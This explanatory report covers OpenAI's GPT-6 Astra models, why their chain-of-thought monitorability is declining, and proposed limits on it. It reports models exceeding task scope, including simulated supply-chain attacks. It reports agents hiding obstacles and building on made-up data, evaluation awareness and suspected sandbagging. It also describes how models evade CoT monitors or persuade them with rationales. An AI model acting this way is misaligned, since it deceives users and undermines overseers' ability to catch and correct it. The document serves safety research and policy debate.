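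Starting with training nevertheless makes sense. OpenAI relies more on monitoring at that stage, and found that Astra's controllability rose during it. A company that checks monitorability during training can also change course before it has a finished product and a release date. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the guidelines might not be enough, but that OpenAI would be far ahead of its current position if it fully carried them out.

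### Has OpenAI published the limit?

In August, OpenAI was already planning to revise its Preparedness Framework, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. The September post said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices, but it gave no limit on the loss of monitoring.

By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. At each stage, OpenAI decides whether the combined protections, including monitoring, are sufficient for what the model can do and access. A bad monitorability result can therefore count against the model, but what is sufficient remains a matter of judgement, and strong results on alignment or containment could outweigh the bad result. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1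 Astra in September, its stated reasons were deception and exceeding the scope of tasks.

The closest thing to a follow-up on the promise is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on November 30. It proposes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

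That proposal would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models cross an agreed level of capability. The limit promised in Astra's system card was for OpenAI's own models and did not depend on an agreement with competitors. As of December 1, 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a number for that limit, a deadline for setting one, or a revised Preparedness Framework that contains it.

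## Why monitorability is falling, and proposals for a common limit

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was still investigating why the model had so much control over its reasoning. Two days earlier, on September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra might be harder to monitor because, according to an anonymous source, OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth, a design that allows more computation for each word a model writes. The report alarmed safety researchers, some of whom called for limits that would bind every developer.

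### What recurrent depth does

Current frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. In an ordinary Transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early one only as text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token, each time feeding the block's output back into its input. Results can therefore return to an earlier layer without becoming text.

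If a model has n layers and passes r times through a block of m of them, the number of steps it can take per token is

depth = n + (r − 1) × m

A model with 100 layers that runs a block of 25 of them four times has a depth of 175. Suppose a calculation requires 7,000 steps in strict order. In the ideal case, a model with a depth of 100 has to write 70 tokens to finish it, and a model with a depth of 175 has to write 40. With enough passes through the block, the model could write only the answer.

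The loop's intermediate results are lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can reliably read. Researchers worry more about a model that repeatedly sends its finished results back to the first layer, for as long as a problem requires, instead of writing them down. They call this extended hidden reasoning neuralese. Astra is far from that point because it still writes a chain of thought.

Looping is attractive because it needs less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less. Hidden reasoning also gives competitors less text to train their own models on.

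### The alarm and the reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the Hugging Face attack partly by reading the agents' chains of thought.

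Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model used recurrence. GPT-4 could do little difficult reasoning in a single step, so a model with at most twice its depth should still have to write out long calculations. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture.

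His figure is good evidence that Astra is not a neuralese model. It is much weaker evidence about how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, because depth measures only how many steps are available, and a better-trained model may do more with each step. UK AISI estimated that Astra's no-CoT time horizon was more than eight times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examined whether the looping was to blame. He found no evidence that it was, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of his article with a summary. He thinks a more likely explanation is that stronger models need less text because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody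 called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

This could explain much of the shortening, but it does not explain why Astra's chains of thought revealed less than Sol's about destructive actions and patients' suggestions even when they were equally long.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, Greenblatt was mainly concerned that developers could scale up the technique until nearly all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Mynet also cites The Information's report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed using the technique.

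Pachocki feared a race too, but he blamed the danger on confused reporting. OpenAI could have reduced the confusion by describing the design before it leaked. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later.

### Three causes in "An Alien Mind"

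Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why he thought CoT monitoring was becoming less reliable. The technique depends on developers grading the results of a model's reasoning during training, but not the reasoning itself. A monitor can then observe the extra capability that comes from written reasoning, but it may still miss bad tendencies that require no reasoning.

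The first cause he names is that this separation is becoming harder to maintain. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, mostly reasoned and then answered. Newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. For example, an agent might explain its plan to another agent in a message that a grader scores. If the agent learns to make such explanations sound harmless, it could start doing the same in its private reasoning.

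The second cause Pachocki gives is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is better pretraining, which has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

Recurrent depth is not on his list, which fits what he had said on X. But the list is his interpretation of OpenAI's internal results, and the essay gives no estimate of how much each cause contributes. He still hopes to improve monitorability, for instance by combining CoT monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals. He expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general.

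### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026), co-written by Pachocki, examines the causes more systematically. It covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Inc. Russia reports that the models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. In the 2025 joint paper's terms, the first tracks the declining necessity of writing out reasoning, and the second tracks how easily a model could override its propensity to do so.

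Two of the four influences raised no-CoT capability. One was lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

Learning to predict text better plausibly helps a model reason silently, because training texts often state a result without showing the steps. For example, to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to arrive at 408 in a single pass. A base model that gets better at such predictions has learned to do more reasoning before it writes anything.

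OpenAI also found that some changes to architecture improved no-CoT capability. Recurrent depth could therefore plausibly account for part of Astra's gain, although the finding does not show how much. The finding also qualifies Pachocki's reassurance in September. Monitoring may well have become harder without any change in design, but a developer's design choices can still make the problem worse.

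Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, and so can training a new model on text that older models wrote. If an older model is good at following instructions about its reasoning, its examples may teach the newer one to do the same. The effect could build up over several generations, even if no developer grades the reasoning directly.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's report in March that a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost most of its controllability during such training. According to The Decoder, OLMo-3-7B was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or an answer key can check each result. Such training often produces longer chains of thought, which are harder to control.

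Training for a commercial agent includes many other tasks, which may require it to follow detailed instructions, write messages that a grader judges, and finish quickly. Some of those tasks could teach it to control its text. The two results are therefore compatible, but the March result is no longer grounds to expect in general that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low, so each developer has to measure the effect of its own training.

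OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, since a model may never use either ability. According to Inc. Russia, the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors in some tests. But OpenAI suggested that low controllability was probably why GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model it released after Astra, could not evade the monitor in the honeypot test. The link between controllability and evasion therefore seems to depend on the task, and measuring either proxy cannot replace testing whether monitors still catch misbehaviour.

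OpenAI nevertheless concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale to more intelligent systems. The result on pretraining is the main reason to take this forecast seriously. Developers can choose a different architecture, alter their reinforcement learning or use less model-generated data, though each choice may reduce performance or cost more money. They would find it much harder to give up lower perplexity, because models are pretrained to reduce it.

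### A shared pledge

A company that holds back to protect readable reasoning may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is why Pachocki wanted company safety frameworks to become widely mandated safety bars, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the period before shared bars existed.

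The simplest shared rule would be a promise not to build models that reason mainly in an unreadable form. Some researchers want a stricter norm, under which no company would ever sacrifice monitorability for performance. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, and said this would require "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Nobody appears to have published a detailed text for such a pledge.

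Adler's description of a red line suggests that companies had already accepted something like one, but the documents available to them were much looser. Korbak and colleagues, who signed only as individuals, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum recommended industry norms that allow other considerations to outweigh monitorability.

A pledge of this kind would concern a model's design rather than a test score. An assessor would need to see the model's code and training plans to check it, because a customer who receives only a summary of the reasoning cannot tell how the model produced that reasoning. The public learned of Astra's design from a leak.

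Companies could evade a pledge by exploiting how it defines its terms. Looping a block four times has much the same effect on hidden reasoning as adding ordinary layers, so a ban on loops would encourage developers to build deeper networks instead. A ban on neuralese would require agreement on how much hidden computation counts as neuralese. Neither ban would cover a model that keeps its old architecture but learns through better pretraining to do more without writing out its reasoning.

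### A cap on opaque computation

A cap would replace the disputed definition with a number. For example, it could limit the longest chain of computation between two written tokens to twice the depth of GPT-4's. This figure comes from Pachocki's reply, though he did not propose it as a rule. An assessor with access to the code could calculate the depth of both models, but outsiders would have to trust the reported ratio, as everyone outside OpenAI did in September.

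Such a cap would have to apply to the largest number of passes the model can make for any token, because some designs vary the number from token to token. A model that made 100 passes for nine tokens out of ten and 5,000 for the tenth would average 590, far fewer than it can make for a single token.

Depth can also be a misleading measure, because a model could satisfy the rule by writing tokens that are uninformative to a reader. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose when researchers added a meaningless count to the question, so meaningless text can evidently support useful computation. An assessor would have to check what the tokens contain as well as how often they appear.

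The more serious problem is that Astra would have met the factor-of-two limit despite its large jump in no-CoT capability. A cap on depth would therefore mainly protect against the much larger loops that Greenblatt fears. To restrict what models can do without a chain of thought, developers could instead cap the no-CoT time horizon, which outsiders can estimate through an API if the developer lets them switch reasoning off. But those estimates vary widely with the choice of tasks, and a model could deliberately underperform on the tasks.

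### A floor on measured monitorability

Developers could also agree on a minimum monitorability score that a model must reach before release. The score would measure what overseers care about, whether the reasoning became harder to monitor because of a change in architecture, an accident in training or the model writing less.

Some of the parts needed for a common limit already exist. Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite, along with the code for calculating the score. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the suite can detect simple models trained to obfuscate their reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and to disclose four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the text improves detection. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI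 and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

That proposal is about disclosure. Turning it into a minimum requirement would mean choosing a score, and the improvement from reading the chain of thought would be a poor choice. Suppose a monitor scores 0.4 with only a model's actions and 0.8 with the chain of thought as well. For the next model, it scores 0.7 and 0.8. The chain of thought now adds 0.1 instead of 0.4, but only because the actions reveal more. A minimum improvement would penalise the second model even though the monitor does just as well overall.

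A floor on overall detection avoids this. It also fits the AI Security Institute's definition of monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. But a developer could meet the floor with a model whose reasoning had become useless for monitoring, as long as monitors could catch the model from its actions in the tests. The floor would also need a separate minimum for sandbagging.

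To check the results, an outside assessor would need the raw chains of thought and would have to use the same monitor for every company's models. If developers ran the tests themselves, they could raise the score with a stronger monitor or a higher reasoning effort than customers use. They could also train on the public tests. Keeping some tests secret and changing them regularly would help, although scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

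### Pachocki's limit based on perplexity

In November, Pachocki proposed a limit that does not depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare the perplexity of their base models and agree on a level they will not go beyond until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors. Further limits could follow. He also wants developers to consider other measurements, and he does not give a number for the first limit.

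OpenAI published its own figures to start the comparison, which Sam Altman called the most important thing the company had published in a while. They give the logarithm of perplexity. If a model reads N tokens and gives the actual token at each position i a probability p_i, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

OpenAI measured this on internal code it had kept out of training. Microsoft then reported a figure for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The conversions in the middle columns below assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

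| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of a chain of thought |
| 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | An OpenAI model with groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, in Pachocki's forecast |

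These small differences accumulate over a text. A model at 0.70 gives a typical 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model at 0.76 does. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which level. He also expects that between 0.68 and 0.70, current methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will recognise tests more often.

OpenAI's study of the causes connects this proposal more firmly to monitorability. If lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, a perplexity limit directly restrains one cause of the decline. A developer can also measure perplexity before training the model to reason or investing in a release. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought a perplexity limit much better than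 a limit on computing power, because a large part of recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

The limit would not cover progress after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was vastly more capable. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and model-generated data, the two influences OpenAI found can raise controllability. Restricting those would require a second limit.

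Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so their models' per-token scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of code. The first splits them into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. The second splits them into 200 tokens at 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the code better, despite its worse score per token. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which would be about 0.29 for the first model and 0.27 for the second. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's directly only because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's data.

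A limit would give developers a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. A developer could leave code similar to the test data out of pretraining, or measure the model and then continue pretraining it. It could also make the model's predictions slightly less confident before the test and undo the change afterwards. An assessor with access to the model and its training records could check for these tactics, but would also need test data that no developer had seen.

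Even an honestly reported measurement may be hard to interpret. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing power, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly an artefact of how the company measured perplexity. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity on a given dataset. Pachocki expects that, as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so successive limits could not be evenly spaced.

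The proposal also needs competitors to join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi points out that securities law might make it hard for the company to publish such figures before December 14.

### Is readable reasoning too fragile for rules?

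OpenAI's forecast also supports an objection to a pledge or a floor. If monitorability falls as models become more intelligent, a rule that requires readable reasoning will eventually forbid further progress, and companies will be tempted to weaken or abandon it. In the meantime, people may trust the reasoning text of a model that passes too much, even as that text becomes less informative each year. On this view, developers would do better to work on alignment, containment and monitors that do not need the text.

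Korbak and colleagues also think monitorability may be fragile, but for that reason they want developers to work to preserve it alongside other safety methods. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the decline results from developers' choices. A rule can influence architecture and training data, but it can do little about better pretraining unless developers are willing to slow down.

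Developers may also be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a model approves and refuses requests equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about its decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

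The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. In models without this loss, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

This is promising evidence against the claim that lost monitorability cannot be recovered, but it comes from models that researchers had degraded on purpose. The method also puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's rule forbids. In addition, a chain of thought can help predict what a model will do without revealing why. For example, if a patient's remark influenced a diagnosis, reasoning that states the diagnosis but omits the remark would still be highly informative about the output.

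A temporary rule is easier to defend than a permanent one. Pachocki's proposal would restrict developers only until they had something better than CoT monitors, and readable reasoning can help them build it. Researchers building a monitor that uses a network's internal activity need cases where they already know what the model was thinking. The chain of thought can supply some of those cases while models still write down many of their intentions.

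## GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: the next two decisions

OpenAI shelved its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because of problems with the model's behaviour. In November, within three months of releasing GPT-6 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

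OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release after internal safety tests. OpenAI said it did so because the model acted deceptively and exceeded the scope of its tasks.

Neither reason concerns monitorability. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported its tests of deception and of obeying restrictions in the alignment chapter and gave monitorability a separate chapter. Reviewers may have recognised GPT-6.1 Astra's deception by reading its reasoning, but that would mean monitoring worked. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that behaves badly in tests, but it is not a precedent for holding one back because its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

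GPT-6 Astra had already shown this problem with scope, sometimes going beyond its assignment in UK AISI's simulated hacking tests. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

These figures weaken OpenAI's earlier case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, which relied on the claim that Astra respected boundaries better than Sol. On this test, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack outside its assignment. The figures also make the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded its scope much more often than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell which.

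### What OpenAI released in November

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the card's text as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

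OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists API prices for GPT-6.2 Astra of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group of separately approved customers, under a scheme called Daybreak Red.

Those restrictions protect against people misusing the model. To address the risk that the model itself misbehaves, OpenAI says it has expanded its misalignment monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for its steps on monitoring and alignment but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

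### Better at evasion, but not better aligned

OpenAI's overview of the card says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring "in some tests", but does not specify which tests or how much better, and both matter. When told to hide its sandbagging, GPT-6 Astra could already get nearly all of it past a CoT-only monitor, so evasion had little room to increase there. That monitor still caught some attempts at open sabotage, so better evasion there would weaken monitoring more in practice.

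Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, thezvi notes. He expects this to be temporary, and thinks OpenAI's CoT monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters. He also sees no sign of a plan to fix this. By contrast, when OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, which thezvi says partly mitigated the problem.

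A developer can train a model to refuse more requests, but it may have no equivalent adjustment for monitor evasion. Training the model to write more revealing reasoning would put direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's rule forbids. The remaining options are to change other parts of the training or to add protections around the model, such as stronger monitors and containment.

The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra was that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI could not make the same case for GPT-6.2 Astra. Monitors had become easier to evade in some tests, but OpenAI found that the new model performed only about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

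OpenAI could answer that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, so a model that behaves about as well and has stronger safeguards should be too. The argument is reasonable if the alignment scores mean the same thing for both models. thezvi doubts that they do, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so similar scores would indicate that the newer model is less aligned.

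OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, which supports him. The increase makes good results less reassuring, and it is harder to explain away than a decline, which could have meant only that the model wrote less about tests.

OpenAI also advertises that the new models produce better results with fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 benchmark of long professional tasks, while using 22% fewer output tokens. It scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

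Lower prices explain only part of that saving. OpenAI cut the price of cached input, which a model has processed before, by 60% and its other token prices by 20%. With the same mix of tokens, the price cuts alone would have reduced the cost to 40–80% of its previous level, so the rest of the saving would have to come from using fewer tokens.

This is good for customers but could be bad for monitoring, since shorter chains of thought accounted for most of the decline in GPT-6 Astra's CoT monitorability. The token counts don't show whether the chains of thought got shorter again, because the model might instead have written shorter answers or made fewer tool calls. OpenAI could resolve this by separately reporting reasoning length at each effort setting customers can choose.

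OpenAI had promised in September not to let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit, but it has not published a number for that limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within it. The wider decline that UK AISI has measured gives little reason to expect an easy recovery. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that parts of that decline came faster than the institute had anticipated.

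### Leaving out the bad news

Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might find that it cannot reach a database, build the rest of the program around made-up data, and then tell the user that the program is ready. OpenAI headed a section of the card "Blocker Deception", so it apparently regards at least some of this behaviour as deceptive.

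The two decisions look inconsistent because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception, then released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on one form of it. The decisions could still be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people much more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, or about more serious matters, but comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI could make its reasoning much clearer by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results alongside those of the two released models, together with the rate of deception it considers acceptable.

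As with similar failures by GPT-5.6 Sol, a CoT-only monitor may miss such omissions. An action-only monitor can detect the failed connection in the record of tool calls and compare it with the final message. If the model also omits the failed connection from its reasoning, the tool calls may be the only evidence of it.

### Low scores from a model that might sandbag

OpenAI's finding on AI self-improvement makes such omissions more important. Its threat model, as quoted by thezvi, says one way a model could cause severe harm is by corrupting research that people use to make later decisions. The model could tamper with test results, plant security flaws in researchers' software, or mislead them about how an experiment went. OpenAI warns that the corrupted work might seem normal and do no damage at first, but could weaken the safety measures for future models.

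A report that leaves out a known problem is mildly misleading, and it can do damage even if the model has no long-term plan. For example, a safety test could look more successful than it was because an agent failed to mention that half of it had not run. Monitors can identify some of these omissions from the agent's actions. But if the harm comes from a poor choice that could have been an honest mistake, such as using a biased sample of training data, monitors have little to go on except the agent's reasoning.

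The self-improvement finding is fairly trustworthy, because a model can hide an ability by underperforming but cannot fake success on the tasks OpenAI used unless it cheats. OpenAI tested whether the model could diagnose failed experiments, write faster programs for an OpenAI chip and improve the training of other models. thezvi singles out the model's large gain on NanoGPT, which measures how far a model can reduce the time needed to train a small language model.

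Low scores are less reliable, and the results on biological threats were mixed. The model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. Outside evaluators also disagreed. thezvi reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts considered the model weak overall at thinking up threats.

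His best explanation is that Astra detected it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. He calls this effectively sandbagging, whether or not the choice was conscious, and sees signs of it in the SecureBio results and some of UK AISI's work. It would explain why Astra barely improved here despite better results in other sciences.

But the evaluators used different tests, and a model can improve at laboratory protocols without getting better at devising threats. Changes to what the model refuses could also lower some scores. The disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI could briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions and test it again. If the copy's scores rose by much more than learning from those answers could explain, the model probably already had the knowledge.

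Monitoring GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning is unlikely to settle the question. OpenAI's specialised sandbagging monitor failed on GPT-6 Astra when evaluators told the model to avoid detection, and GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evasion gives no reason to expect the monitor to work better on it.

### Unconfirmed: a monitor that read more and caught less

Unconfirmed figures attributed to UK AISI suggest a different problem, in the monitor rather than the model it watches. As the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The account below of OpenAI's restriction on the institute is also unconfirmed, so neither it nor these figures should count for or against the release yet.

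If the figures are right, reading the reasoning raised the monitor's miss rate by 32 percentage points. In OpenAI's 2025 research, by contrast, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help. For the figures to be right, the reasoning must have worsened this monitor's judgement in many cases.

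One possible cause is that the agent's rationale persuades the monitor. A monitor may flag an agent for uploading code to someone else's project, but may not if it also reads three paragraphs on why the assignment permits the upload. GPT-6 Astra has produced such rationales before. For example, it described redirecting requests to an unmonitored server as an isolated test.

The two models might also share blind spots, since one is the other's successor, but this could explain the gap only if the blind spots concerned the reasoning, for instance if the same excuses persuaded both models. If both instead failed to recognise that certain actions were forbidden, the monitor would miss those violations with or without the reasoning. The monitor might also be deliberately lenient towards a related model, but the miss rates don't particularly support this.

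Researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying one thing at a time. They could give the same transcripts to a monitor from another developer. If its miss rate did not rise when it read the reasoning, a weakness specific to OpenAI's models would be more likely. They could also remove the justifications from the reasoning, leaving only statements of fact. If the original monitor then caught more violations, persuasion would be the better explanation.

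The figures come without sample sizes. If each rate came from a separate set of 40 violations, the 95% margin of error on the 32-point gap would be about ±20 points. With 400 violations in each set, it would be about ±6 points.

The false-alarm rate is also needed. Suppose the monitor cleared 50% of harmless runs when it saw only actions and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. Its g-mean² score would rise from 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.41 to 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47, even though it caught 49% of violations instead of 81%. The reasoning would have made the monitor more lenient overall, including towards the many harmless actions that had looked suspicious out of context.

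The result would still matter for how companies set up their monitors. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a typical monitor is a frontier AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's main defence of GPT-6 Astra was that monitors with access to both worked reliably. A company could protect itself by running an action-only monitor alongside a full-context one and investigating whenever either raised a flag. On the reported figures, the pair would miss at most 19% of violations, but it would raise more false alarms. Such combinations are worth testing because, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, many monitoring techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly.

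OpenAI also reportedly asked UK AISI, as a temporary measure, to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Preventing copying is a plausible motive, since OpenAI says it strengthened its defences against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) for this release. But the rule would also exclude an open-weight model running on the institute's own computers, which would not pass the text to a competitor. It would also stop the institute from comparing monitors from different developers, which could be the best way to find a blind spot specific to OpenAI's models.

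Axios reported in November that staff were concerned about unreleased models. This report is also unconfirmed and relies on unnamed sources. Even if staff were concerned, that would not establish what tests of those models had found or whether monitorability was one of the reasons for their concern.

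## Independent review: the arguments, the pilots and the law

OpenAI, which decided to release GPT-6 Astra, also produced most of the published evidence on how readable the model's reasoning is. UK AISI ran separate tests but had little time for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal models, data and staff. Anthropic has since given one group roughly the access its own risk staff have, while OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four groups. The main laws on frontier AI do not set a minimum for monitorability, though some could affect a release indirectly.

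### Why a developer's own findings may not be enough

A developer that reports on monitorability chooses the tests, the monitor and the score it considers acceptable, and each choice can change the result. Several of OpenAI's choices were clearly right, but an outsider who doubted one could not read the transcripts behind it.

OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about its staff's use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. A reviewer of monitorability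 could similarly examine whether three positive cases are enough for a score, or whether a monitor made the mistakes a developer attributes to it.

Commercial pressure can bias these judgements even if everyone is honest. By the time a developer tests a finished model, it has paid for the training and may have planned a launch. A bad score could delay the launch, so staff have more reason to look for errors in bad scores than in good ones. OpenAI resisted this pressure at least once, when it disclosed that monitor errors had made Astra look better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, but readers depended on the company to disclose them.

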